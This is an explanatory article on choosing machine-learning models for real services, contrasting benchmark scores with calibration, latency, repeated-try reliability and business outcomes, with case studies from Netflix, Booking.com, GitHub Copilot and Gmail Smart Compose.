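# Choosing machine-learning models for a real service: when speed, calibration and other requirements should outweigh benchmark scores

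## What a benchmark score measures and what a service needs

A machine-learning model is a program that engineers fit to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Choosing a model for deployment means deciding which of several trained models will do a job in a working service, such as filtering mail or answering customers' questions. Several models can usually do the same job, so researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are shared collections of test questions with known answers. They rank the models by a standard metric, the score normally used for that task. The ranking is easy to produce and read, and buyers rely on it as much as researchers do.

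A service also has requirements that the standard metric leaves out. People are waiting for answers, computing costs money, and some mistakes do far more damage than others. The top-ranked model can therefore be the wrong one to use.

### How a test score comes about

Accuracy is the simplest standard metric. A team sets aside n examples that the model never saw in training, runs the model once on each, and divides the number of right answers by n. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, write it like this:

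accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ)

Here ŷᵢ is the model's answer to example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and 1(…) equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. A model with 900 right answers out of 1,000 has an accuracy of 90%. Flores and colleagues also used a language model to go through 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric for yes-or-no classifiers at both the general machine-learning conference and the fairness conference, with a share above 50% at each. At the health conference, a ranking measure called AUC, explained below, was more common.

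Anyone who reads an accuracy score as a forecast of how the model will do in service makes four assumptions:

- **The test inputs resemble the service's.** A shop's customers may start asking about a product that did not exist when researchers wrote the test.
- **Every error costs the same.** A bank usually loses more on a fraud it lets through than on an honest payment it holds up.
- **An answer may take any time.** A suggestion for the next word is worthless once the writer has typed it.
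- **One try per question is enough.** An assistant that gets the same kind of request thousands of times a day has to handle it correctly every time.

### Test inputs and live traffic

Offline evaluation tests a model on stored data without showing its outputs to users. A shop might take last month's searches and check how often a new search model ranks the product the customer bought in its top five results. This takes an afternoon and puts no customer at risk. But last month's customers were reacting to the old model's results, so the stored data cannot show what they would have done with different ones.

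An A/B test can show whether a new search model leads more of a shop's visitors to buy something. The shop gives half its visitors the new search and the other half the old one, then compares how many in each group buy. Because visitors are assigned at random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the model. The test takes time, and some customers get the worse version while it runs. Most testing of machine-learning systems happens before release, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). Testing on live traffic comes afterwards, through A/B tests and canary releases, which give a small share of users the new version first.

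Models can do worse on live inputs that differ from the test data. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, where models did worse on new images that researchers collected. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026), Seegmiller and Preum used a million real queries that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They fine-tuned three small open models on prompts from one period, user group or region. They then compared each model, on prompts from a different period, group or region, with a copy fine-tuned on data from that same source. With GPT-4o as the judge, the models trained on data from a different source than the test prompts lost 73% of these comparisons on average.

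That 73% is the share of contests lost, not a drop in accuracy, and a model can lose most contests by a small margin. The result covers narrowly trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, not the largest systems. For a team planning a launch, the differences between prompts may be more useful. On the MAUVE similarity scale, where lower means more different, prompts from different months scored 0.54 on average and prompts from different regions 0.05. Opening a service in a new country can thus change its inputs far more than running it for a few more months.

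A benchmark score may not carry over to a service even when the inputs are identical, because the tested system and the served one may differ. Researchers usually run benchmarks through an API, the connection that lets one program call another, while most people use a chat app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts both ways to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in spring 2026. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and repeated API runs agreed with each other slightly more often. For ChatGPT, the accuracy gap was about as large as the gap between two successive models, GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the apps' behaviour by adding the apps' presumed hidden instructions and changing the settings, but this did not reliably close the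 gap. Part of the gap may come from different model versions, because they could match each app to an API model only approximately. Whatever the cause, a team that sells a chat app should test the app itself.

### What a mistake costs

Most models that make yes-or-no decisions first produce a score, and the service acts when the score reaches a threshold. A mail filter with a threshold of 0.9 moves a message to the spam folder if it scores 0.9 or more. With a threshold of 0.5, the same filter catches more spam but also sends more real mail to the spam folder.

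Accuracy gives all mistakes the same weight. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 card payments are fraudulent. A model that approves everything is 98% accurate. A second model blocks 15 of the 20 frauds along with 35 honest payments, which makes 40 mistakes and an accuracy of 96%. If a missed fraud costs the bank $200 and a blocked honest payment costs $5, the less accurate model's mistakes cost $1,175, compared with $4,000 for approving everything.

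Flores and colleagues set out the general rule behind this. Let c be the loss from a false alarm and 1 − c the loss from a miss, scaled so that the two add up to 1. If a case has probability p of being positive, the average loss is (1 − p) · c from acting on it and p · (1 − c) from leaving it alone. Acting is better whenever p is greater than c, so the best threshold is c. For the bank, c is 5/205, so it should block any payment with more than about a 2.4% chance of fraud. Accuracy corresponds to c = ½, which counts a miss and a false alarm equally. It would do so even in prostate cancer screening, an example from the same paper, where a miss can end in death and a false alarm in needless treatment with lasting side effects.

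AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two frauds score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest payments score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The fraud scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one fraud and one honest payment, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases. The bank's rule also depends on the probabilities themselves, because a 2.4% threshold makes sense only if about 24 in 1,000 payments given a 2.4% probability of fraud are fraudulent. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives 90% on each of 100 cases and is right on 70, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

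Lowering that 90% to 70%, and lowering the model's other probabilities without changing their order, would correct the stated figure for those 100 cases. The AUC would stay the same, since no two cases would swap places. Likewise, halving the scores of the five payments above gives 0.45, 0.2, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the fraudulent payment still scores higher in five of the six pairs. Engineers can often make this kind of correction after training, but a leaderboard that ranks by AUC doesn't show that a model needs it.

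The usual measure of the problem is expected calibration error (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe the procedure. Sort the predictions into bins by stated confidence, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each bin, take the gap between the average confidence and the share of predictions that were right. Then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of all predictions:

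ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

|Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total, acc is the share that were right and conf is the average confidence. Add to the 100 overconfident cases another 300 on which the model gives 60% and is right on 180, exactly as often as it should be. The ECE is then (100/400) · 0.20 + (300/400) · 0, which is 0.05.

The weights keep a bin with a handful of predictions from counting as much as a bin with thousands, which is why papers usually report this version, according to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026). An average can still hide a serious error. In the example, the ECE is 0.05 despite a 20-point error on a quarter of the cases. For applications that cannot tolerate such errors, the same text suggests the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. A model can also have a low ECE without being useful. One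 that gives every card payment a 2% chance of fraud would be perfectly calibrated on the bank's 1,000 payments but could not distinguish fraudulent payments from legitimate ones.

A model's probabilities can get worse even as its accuracy improves. Guo and colleagues trained a network to sort small photographs into 100 classes, and late in training its error rate on the test images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse. They concluded that the neural networks of the time were generally overconfident. That is no longer a general rule, since *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found families of image models that were both highly accurate and well calibrated. A team has to measure each candidate's calibration because it can't be inferred from the model's accuracy or age.

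### How long an answer takes

Latency is the time from a request to its answer. Suppose a service answers 98 requests in 100 milliseconds each and 2 in 3 seconds each. The mean is 158 milliseconds, a time that no user experienced. Engineers therefore prefer percentile latency. The p90 is the time within which the service answers 90% of requests, and the p99 is the time within which it answers 99%. Here the p90 is 100 milliseconds and the p99 is 3 seconds.

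Two slow requests in a hundred may sound tolerable, but many tasks need more than one call. If a task makes ten calls and each is slow 2% of the time, independently of the others, all ten are fast with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The other 18% of tasks meet at least one three-second wait. (In practice slow calls tend to come in clusters, when a machine has too much to do, and then the share of affected tasks is lower.)

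Large services make this much worse by splitting each request across many machines. *The Tail at Scale*, by Jeffrey Dean and Luiz André Barroso (2013), gives the example of servers that are slow only once in 100 requests. A user request that waits for 100 such servers is slow 63% of the time. In a real Google service, the p99 was 10 milliseconds for a single server's reply and 140 milliseconds for all the replies to arrive. Waiting for only 95% of the replies reduced it to 70 milliseconds, so the slowest 5% accounted for half the delay.

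Dean and Barroso treat speed as part of a search engine's quality, and prefer good results now to the best results later. Google's search systems therefore occasionally sent users slightly incomplete results instead of waiting for the slowest servers. A benchmark that scores only the results would give these a lower score, without counting the time saved.

Delays can also come from parts of a service other than the model, so it is worth finding the cause before giving up accuracy for a faster model. In one of Google's tests, a program that had waited 10 milliseconds for data sent the same request to a second machine and used whichever reply came first. This cut the time within which 99.9% of the reads finished from 1,800 milliseconds to 74, and required 2% more requests.

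Throughput is the number of requests a system handles per second. A machine that takes 200 milliseconds per request and works on one at a time has a throughput of 5. Ten such machines have a throughput of 50, but each request still takes 200 milliseconds. If 60 requests arrive every second, a queue builds up and latency rises. The service can pay for more machines or process several requests together. The second option, called batching, usually makes each request wait a little longer.

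### Being right every time

Benchmarks usually report the chance that a single try succeeds. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistently leading language models get easy questions right. One question asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. People who tried the originals once, without tools, got 91% right.

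Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on every question and worked out three figures from the results: the chance of being right on one try, on four tries at the same question, and on four tries at all four questions in a family, sixteen answers in total. These are the five best models by the strictest figure:

| Model | One try | Same question, four tries | Whole family, sixteen tries |
|---|---|---|---|
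| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

Models that answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly in one try averaged only 86% when every answer in a family had to be right. Repetition alone lowered the average only from about 97% to between 95% and 96%, and most of the drop came from the variants. A model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the others, so each extra question raised the chance of at least one error, much as each extra call raised the chance of a delay in the ten-call example.

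The test includes only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed, so the 86% does not estimate how models do on everyday requests. Errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, so the risk is lower for a service that handles only text.

The stricter figure ranks the 18 models in almost the same order as single-try accuracy, with only two neighbouring pairs trading places, but it changes the gaps between them. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind on whole families. The ordinary score is therefore enough for a team that only wants the best model, but a team that needs to know whether any model is reliable enough to run without a person checking needs the stricter figure.

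Making a model more reliable can also make it slower. Gemini 4 Carbon got 63% of families entirely right at its low reasoning setting, with 29 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per answer, and 80.5% at its high setting, with about 6,600. The extra tokens take time to generate. Gemini 4 Neon showed no such gain. It scored 86.8% with about 800 tokens and 85.8% with nearly 10,000, a difference well within the margin of error.

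## Netflix and Booking.com, where better predictions did not always improve the product

In 2006 Netflix, then mainly a DVD-by-post rental company, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. A team won the prize three years later, but Netflix never put the winning entry into service. The travel site Booking.com later found that when its engineers replaced a working model with one that scored better offline, the size of the improvement poorly predicted how much the business gained.

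### A prize for predicting stars

Netflix wanted better recommendations, which are hard to measure. In 2013 Amatriain, in *Big & Personal*, an account from inside the company, explained that Netflix therefore picked a substitute that was easier to score: how close a predicted rating comes to the one to five stars that the customer actually gives. The standard metric was the root-mean-square error (RMSE), and lower is better:

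RMSE = √[ (1/n) · Σᵢ (r̂ᵢ − rᵢ)² ]

Here r̂ᵢ is the predicted rating, rᵢ the real one and n the number of ratings. Squaring makes large misses count more. Three predictions that miss by 0.5, 0.5 and 2 stars have an RMSE of 1.22, although the average miss is 1 star.

RMSE also counts every film equally, while a customer only looks at the few that the service puts first. In this invented example, two models predict one customer's ratings of three films:

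| | Real rating | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 5 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Film B | 4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Film C | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| RMSE | | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Model 1 has less than half the error of Model 2, but it would wrongly recommend film B first. Model 2 puts the films in the right order, even though each of its predicted ratings is off by a full star.

A year into the contest, the team Korbell won an interim prize with an improvement of 8.43%. Its entry combined 107 algorithms and took more than 2,000 hours of work. Netflix received the source code and looked at the two algorithms that performed best on their own. One was matrix factorization, which gives each customer and each film a short list of numbers and predicts a rating by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. It had an RMSE of 0.8914. The other was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural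 network with one hidden layer, which had an RMSE of 0.8990. A weighted sum of the two had an RMSE of 0.88.

Netflix put two algorithms from its rating-prediction contest into service after modifying them. The contest versions could handle 100 million ratings, but Netflix had more than 5 billion, and the algorithms could not adapt as customers added more. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) reported in *The Netflix Recommender System* that Netflix was still predicting ratings with algorithms from the contest nine years after the contest began.

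The entry that won the $1 million blended hundreds of models. Netflix tested some of the entry's new methods and decided the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering needed to run them. There may not have been much accuracy left to gain. People's ratings are noisy, which limits how accurately any model can predict them, and Amatriain puts that limit fairly close to the prize threshold. He suggests this may be why the last small improvements took so much effort.

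By then Netflix also had a different product. For a DVD service, a star rating was the main sign that a customer had watched the film at all. Streaming showed the company what people played, for how long, on which device, and which recommendations they ignored. It also left less time to make a good suggestion. According to Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, having looked at 10 to 20 titles. The job was now to put the right few titles in front of each member, and a predicted rating was just one input. Amatriain gives a basic version of such a ranking:

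score = w₁ · popularity + w₂ · predicted rating + b

The system learns the weights w₁ and w₂ from members' past choices. The constant b is the same for every title, so it doesn't affect the order. A more accurate rating can improve this score through only one of its two terms, and Netflix later added many more terms.

Netflix got two algorithms from the prize that it used for years, so it seems too harsh to call the prize a waste of money, as people sometimes do. Netflix chose not to deploy the final gains in accuracy, which would have taken the most resources to run and improved a metric that mattered less than it had in 2006.

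### Why Netflix's offline tests misled it

Netflix earns its money from subscriptions, so it judges a recommender in A/B tests by whether members stay. These tests typically last two to six months and need many members. Suppose half the members in each group keep their subscription. With 2 million members per group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2 · 0.5 · 0.5 / 2,000,000), or 0.05 percentage points. Netflix can distinguish a difference from chance only if it is at least about twice that, or 0.1 points. The company therefore also tracks how many hours people stream, which is strongly correlated with retention.

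Improving one part of a product can fail to improve the product as a whole. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt say that when a new algorithm filled a row of titles, Netflix members often watched more from that row but not more overall, sometimes because they watched less from other rows.

Testing every idea this way would take years, so Netflix uses offline tests to decide which ones deserve an A/B test. To compare 100 variants of a ranking algorithm, engineers have each variant rank the catalogue for a sample of members, using only data up to two days ago. They then check where each variant ranked the titles those members have played since. One way to summarize the results is the mean reciprocal rank, which averages the scores of the played titles. A title ranked first scores 1, second 1/2, and fourth 1/4, so if two members each played one title, and those titles ranked first and fourth, the mean is 0.625.

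Offline tests have the same flaw as the shop's search logs described earlier, because people could only react to what the old system showed them. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt point out that a new algorithm that recommends very different titles will look bad in such a test, because few members had a chance to play those titles from a recommendation. They relied heavily on offline tests "for lack of a better option", and found them less predictive of A/B results than they wanted. Human judgement also failed to predict the A/B result when Netflix compared two lists of titles similar to *House of Cards*. People tended to prefer the list that included the original British series, but the other list, which leaned more towards popular titles, did better in the A/B test.

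Deep learning, which uses neural networks with several layers, at first made the disagreement worse. *Deep learning for recommender systems* (Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues, 2021) reports that at Netflix, deep networks given only the record of who had watched what did not clearly beat well-tuned simpler models. They beat those models once engineers added other kinds of information. In one model, using the exact time of each viewing instead of sorting times into categories improved the offline ranking metrics by more than 30 percentage points.

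Some large offline gains disappeared in A/B tests, and in rare cases the new model did worse than the old one. Steck and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' power. Netflix trains its models on short-term signals such as plays, but wants long-term satisfaction. A more powerful model fits the short-term signals closely, even where they don't match long-term satisfaction, while a simple model may fit them too loosely for the mismatch to matter.

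Netflix responded by working on its metrics along with its models, over a series of tests. One method was off-policy evaluation, which uses stored data to estimate how a different recommender would have done. It works best if the service sometimes picks titles at random and records the chance of each one appearing. If a member plays a title that had a 1-in-10 chance, the play counts ten times, to make up for the times the title wasn't shown. The randomness makes some recommendations slightly worse, but Netflix found that the initial effect could be too small to measure. Netflix also trained models on titles that members had found through search, because the recommender had not influenced those choices.

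Deep learning eventually brought large improvements in both offline and online results. Steck and colleagues describe the online results without giving numbers, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the new metrics and how much from the richer data.

### Booking.com's 23 comparisons

Booking.com measured the same problem. In 2019 three of its researchers, Lucas Bernardi, Themis Mavridis and Pablo Estevez, published a paper about some 150 models that the company had deployed. Some of these predict whether a visitor is travelling with children or would accept other dates. Others rank destinations or pick out useful sentences from reviews. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), a summary of the paper, reports that machine-learning projects tended to bring higher returns than the company's other successful projects. Bernardi and colleagues also asked whether models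 with better predictions were worth more to the company.

Each comparison paired a model that had already proved its value in a randomized trial with a newer one meant to replace it. Motohashi (2019), in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, reproduces the paper's description of how offline and business gains were measured. The offline gain was the relative change in AUC for classification models, or in mean reciprocal rank for ranking models. The business gain was the relative change in a business metric, such as the share of visitors who book, when a new trial compared the two models.

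Across 23 such pairs, 46 models in all, the correlation between offline gains and business gains was −0.1, according to Data Science Central's *Surprise*. It would be close to 1 if bigger offline gains went with bigger business gains.

A correlation of −0.1 is close to no relationship, but 23 pairs are too few to be conclusive. The usual formula gives a 90% interval from about −0.44 to 0.26, which is evidence against a strong positive link among these models but leaves room for a weak one. The data also don't cover the step from no model to a first model, because every baseline in the comparison had already passed a trial.

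### Four reasons a better model may add nothing

Bernardi and colleagues offer four explanations, one of which is that improving a model eventually adds little value. Booking.com has a model that identifies visitors who are probably travelling as a family, so that the site can remind them to enter the number of children. Once the model catches most families, a more accurate version sends only a few more useful reminders. In an earlier paper, *Learning to Match*, Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi (2018) call such models loosely coupled to the business, because a good-enough model makes the feature possible and after that only large gains in accuracy noticeably affect sales.

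Another explanation is that two good models mostly agree, and a new model can only change the outcome for visitors it treats differently. Mavridis and colleagues calculate the maximum disagreement between a yes-or-no model that is right 80% of the time and a successor that is right 90% of the time. If the two never make the same mistake, they differ on the 20% of cases the old model got wrong and the 10% the new one gets wrong, or 30% in total. In practice they share many mistakes. Motohashi's slides give a case in which the new model corrects half of the old one's errors and adds new errors on 5% of cases, so the two differ on only 15%. The maximum falls as models improve, to 8% at accuracies of 95% and 97%. Ranking models are less affected because two long lists can differ in many ways, although the top of the list tends to stay the same.

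The third explanation is that engineers optimize a stand-in for what the company wants. Clicks are an attractive training target because they are plentiful and immediate, while bookings are rare. One Booking.com model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one on the screen. Visitors clicked on them, presumably to compare, but faced so many near-identical choices that fewer visitors booked. The offline metric would have shown an improvement while sales fell, which is what Steck and colleagues feared from stronger models.

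Finally, accurate predictions can unsettle people. Bernardi and colleagues call this the "uncanny valley", a term usually applied to robots that look almost human, and give the example of a system that recommended destinations. This is the hardest of the four to check, because a fall in bookings shows that something put visitors off, but not that the accuracy of the predictions unsettled them.

The 2018 paper also describes a problem with the offline score. Engineers can check some predictions for only part of the audience. For example, a model might predict which visitors will make a special request, such as a late check-in. Because guests make these requests when they book, engineers can score the model only on people who booked, although it also makes predictions about everyone who didn't.

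### Testing two models where they disagree

Good models mostly agree, so most visitors in an ordinary A/B test between two of them don't help to compare them. Booking.com runs both models for each visitor and includes the visitor in the experiment only if the models would lead to different pages. The site then randomly chooses which model to use for that visitor.

Testing only the visitors for whom the models differ can make a test much shorter. Suppose two models differ for 15% of visitors, who book at about the same rate as everyone else, and the new model raises their bookings by 2%. Across all visitors, the gain is only 0.3%. The number of people a test needs grows with the inverse square of the effect, so a test on all visitors would need 1/0.15², or about 44 times as many people as a test on the affected ones. Only about one visitor in seven qualifies for the restricted test, but it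 still finishes in about a seventh of the time. The team then has to convert the 2% result back to 0.3% to report the gain for the whole site.

Running two models also takes longer than running one, and the delay could hide the benefit of better predictions. Mavridis and colleagues separate the two effects with three groups of visitors. The first group gets the existing page. For the second, the site runs the new model but ignores its output, so it gets only the delay. The third gets both the delay and the new predictions. Comparing the second group with the first shows the effect of the delay, and comparing the third with the second shows the effect of the predictions.

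Booking.com also measured the effect of delay directly, by deliberately slowing down its pages. Increasing latency by about 30% reduced conversions, the visits that end in a booking, by about 0.5%. By that measure, the model in the example above would lose more bookings than it gained if it made every page 30% slower, since it adds only 0.3%. A single experiment doesn't show the effect of a 10% slowdown, and people choosing a hotel may be more patient than people typing a message. In response to the result, Booking.com built its own software for fast predictions. It also prefers models with fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and computes some answers in advance.

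### Whether selection hides a real link

Offline gains may predict more than the 23 comparisons suggest, because most models never reach an A/B test. According to *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025), offline estimates usually remove most candidates, and only a few go on to a live experiment. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft's engineers did 223 training runs for Copilot's code suggestions and tried 24 candidates in A/B tests.

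This matters because a correlation shrinks when everyone in the sample is similar. Height helps in basketball, but among professionals, who are nearly all tall, it says much less about who is best. The same can happen to offline scores. Let r be the correlation among all candidates, and let u be the spread of offline scores among the tested ones divided by the spread among all of them. If the relationship is linear, with equal scatter throughout, the correlation among the tested models is

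r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose that the correlation r is 0.5 and that only the top tenth of candidates, by offline score, reach an A/B test. For bell-shaped scores, u is then about 0.41, and the correlation falls to 0.23. A/B tests also add noise. If half of the variation in measured business gains is chance, the correlation drops to about 0.16, which is inside Booking.com's interval. Offline scores could therefore be useful for rejecting bad candidates and still fail to rank the good ones.

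Selection is only a possible explanation for the weak correlation. Some of the new models in Booking.com's comparison had scored no better offline than the models they were meant to replace, so the selection can't have been as strict as in this calculation. The correlation would also be weak without any selection if better predictions had stopped adding value.

*Continuous Attribution of Episodical Outcomes for More Efficient and Targeted Online Measurement*, a 2022 paper on measuring bookings at Airbnb, warns that random variation in bookings can easily weaken their measured correlation with another metric. When an experiment's true effect is close to zero, the measured effect on bookings can even have the wrong sign. The paper proposes a steadier online metric that gives each viewing of a listing an estimated value. This metric had less than half the variance of bookings, and across 31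 experiments its results had a 97% correlation with the booking results. Both metrics are online, so the correlation is not evidence about offline tests. It does suggest that a team should reduce the noise in its business metric before concluding that a model's quality makes no difference.

A better check on the selection argument is to test models that differ offline by design. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, did roughly this at the German online shop OTTO, using a single model that can serve several groups of customers with different offline scores for each. In a large live experiment, offline metrics were significantly associated with click-through rate, the share of clicks that led to a purchase, and the number of units sold. Offline and online gains also rose together in a 2026 study of search and conversions, covered in the next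 section. OTTO's result concerns recommendations based on a customer's current visit, and different metrics might predict online results at another shop.

How well offline metrics match live results can also depend on where a model sits in a larger system. An advertising system may first pick a broad set of candidate ads, often by several routes at once, and then narrow it in a step called pre-ranking. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) compared offline metrics with revenue from live tests and found that the correlation was generally higher for pre-ranking than for the first step. This is probably because a model on one of several routes supplies only some of the ads, so the other routes dilute any improvement. Offline scores also change with how researchers filter the data, which items they let the model choose from, and how they split the data into training and test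 sets, according to *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026).

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types, and in 2026 Microsoft's engineers replaced its separate models for completing and editing code with one model that does both. In offline tests, the new model correctly completed 82.3% of gaps of several lines, compared with 75.9% for the old editing model alone. In an A/B test against the old pair, the new model showed suggestions 10.8% faster, but programmers dismissed 12.2% more of them and kept 13.3% less of the suggested text after 30 seconds.

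The engineers then changed how the editor handled suggestions, for instance by not repeating a suggestion that a programmer had just ignored. With the same model, dismissals were now 10.1% lower than with the old pair, and the loss of kept text shrank to 3.3%, too little to distinguish from chance. The fall in dismissals is also uncertain, because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the twelve metrics tested. The offline score was identical in both experiments, and the gain in speed was almost identical.

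## Gmail Smart Compose and the 60-millisecond limit

Gmail's Smart Compose suggests the next few words while someone writes an email. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google built it for a service with more than 1.5 billion users. Google required 90% of suggestions to arrive within 60 milliseconds. This p90 was a hard limit, meaning that any model that missed it was ruled out. Most of the advanced models Google tried improved the suggestions but missed the limit.

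Chen and colleagues cite earlier research that a system feels instantaneous if it responds within about 100 milliseconds. Someone typing 60 words a minute presses a key about every 200 milliseconds, so a slow suggestion can appear after the writer has typed past it. They report no experiment like Booking.com's, which deliberately slowed down pages to see how many bookings it would lose, so it is unclear how much writers would have minded 100 milliseconds instead of 60.

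### From a keystroke to a suggestion

Almost every keystroke sends a new request to a Smart Compose server, which handles it in four steps:

1. The server converts the subject line, the previous email, the date and the writer's region into lists of numbers. It does this once and reuses the result.
2. The model reads the message so far. Gmail keeps sending the same writer to the same server, so the server can store its earlier work and read only what is new.
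3. The model extends the text by a method called beam search. It takes the best few continuations it has found, adds the likeliest next words to each, and keeps only the best of the results. It repeats this until each continuation reaches the end of a sentence or a maximum length. If the writer is in the middle of a word, the first addition has to complete that word.
4. The server compares the best continuation's confidence score with a threshold. If the score is too low, Gmail shows nothing.

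The confidence score is the average log probability per word. If a model gives the three words of a suggestion probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is (ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.7)/3, or about −0.23. Dividing by the number of words keeps long suggestions from nearly always scoring worse than short ones. The team sets the threshold so that suggestions appear on a chosen share of requests.

Beam search builds a continuation one word at a time, so ten words take ten runs of the model in a row. To meet the 60-millisecond limit, each run would have to finish in 6 milliseconds, even if nothing else took any time.

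### Two metrics that disagree

Chen and colleagues trained their models on English emails and scored them in two ways. Log perplexity is the standard metric for language models. In its usual form, it averages the negative log of the probability that the model gave to each word the writer actually typed:

log perplexity = −(1/n) · Σᵢ ln p(wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the i-th word and n is the number of words. Lower values are better. The other metric, ExactMatch, is the share of the suggestions a model would show that exactly match the writer's next words. The overall figure is a weighted average for suggestions of up to 15 words. To compare the models fairly, the engineers first adjusted each model's threshold so that all of them made suggestions equally often.

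They compared two kinds of network. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. A Transformer looks back at all the earlier words at every step, so each new word takes longer than the one before. The last column below gives the average time per suggestion on ordinary processors, relative to the small LSTM:

| Model | Parameters | Log perplexity | ExactMatch, five words | ExactMatch, overall | Relative time |
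|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small LSTM | 80 million | 3.26 | 31.82% | 66.99% | 1.0 |
| Larger LSTM | 172 million | 3.13 | 36.18% | 68.31% | 2.2 |
| Small Transformer | 84 million | 3.08 | 41.10% | 66.94% | 2.1 |
| Largest Transformer | 310 million | 2.90 | 43.92% | 67.73% | 4.0 |

The largest Transformer clearly had the best log perplexity, at 2.90 compared with 3.26 for the small LSTM. With natural logs, that difference means the Transformer typically gave the right word a 43% higher probability. But it took four times as long as the small LSTM, and its overall ExactMatch was only 0.74 percentage points higher. The larger LSTM had the best overall ExactMatch despite coming third on log perplexity. The paper gives no margins of error, so the larger LSTM's half-point lead over the largest Transformer may mean little.

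For suggestions of similar length, the slowdown was greater than the overall factor of four. The largest Transformer took 6.5 times as long as the small LSTM for suggestions of one to five words, 4.8 times as long for six to ten words, and 5.6 times as long for eleven to fifteen. The overall ratio is lower presumably because the Transformer produced more short suggestions.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the Transformers' gains in log perplexity came mostly where the models' confidence was too low for Gmail to show a suggestion. For example, suppose half of all words are easy, and two models both give them a probability of 90%. On the hard half, one model gives the right word a probability of 0.1% and the other gives it 0.2%. Their log perplexities are 3.51 and 3.16, a gap about as large as the one in the table. But both models' probabilities for the hard words are too low for Gmail to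 suggest them, so the writer would see no difference.

This remains a hypothesis. Testing it directly would require log perplexity computed only at the points where a suggestion appears, which the paper doesn't report. The paper does show that the Transformers were much better at long suggestions. On five-word suggestions, the largest Transformer beat the small LSTM by 12 points. The overall average hardly reflects this advantage because most suggestions are short.

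Whether the average should reflect it depends on what Google wanted from the feature. A correct five-word suggestion saves about five times as much typing as a correct one-word suggestion. Chen and colleagues report that Smart Compose saved users over a billion characters a week. A metric that counted saved characters would have favoured the Transformers more than ExactMatch did, but the difference might still not have justified four times the latency.

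### What Google put into service

The engineers had tried several ways of giving a model the subject line and the previous email. The method they judged most suitable for production averages the word embeddings in each field and adds the averages to the model's input at every step. This improved the small LSTM's log perplexity from 3.39 to 3.26 with only 3% more parameters. That gain of 0.13 is over a third of the further gain from using the largest Transformer.

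Chen and colleagues tested this design with both LSTMs and Transformers. They don't give the size of the English production model. It was probably an LSTM, since they say the Transformers had better quality but explain their choice by citing the latency limit and the very high number of requests.

Google deployed one shared model for Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese, partly because a single model is easier to maintain. The model uses word fragments because a vocabulary of whole words from four languages would have made it too slow. In tests with the small LSTM design, the shared model lowered ExactMatch from 75.90% to 71.73% in Spanish and raised it from 69.04% to 72.65% in Portuguese, compared with separate models that used whole words. The Portuguese score rose even though log perplexity got worse, from 3.15 to 3.48.

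Google also found a cheap way to improve the suggestions. For each user, it trained a small model that mostly counts how often short sequences of words occur in that person's sent mail. The server then mixes the two models' predictions:

P = α · P(personal) + (1 − α) · P(global)

In offline tests, a weight α of 0.4 worked best. After the launch, the share of suggestions that people accepted rose by about 6% and ExactMatch by 10%, both in relative terms. The largest Transformer's overall ExactMatch was 1.1% higher than the small LSTM's, also in relative terms. The two ExactMatch gains come from different tests, but they suggest that adapting suggestions to the writer helped more than a bigger network would have.

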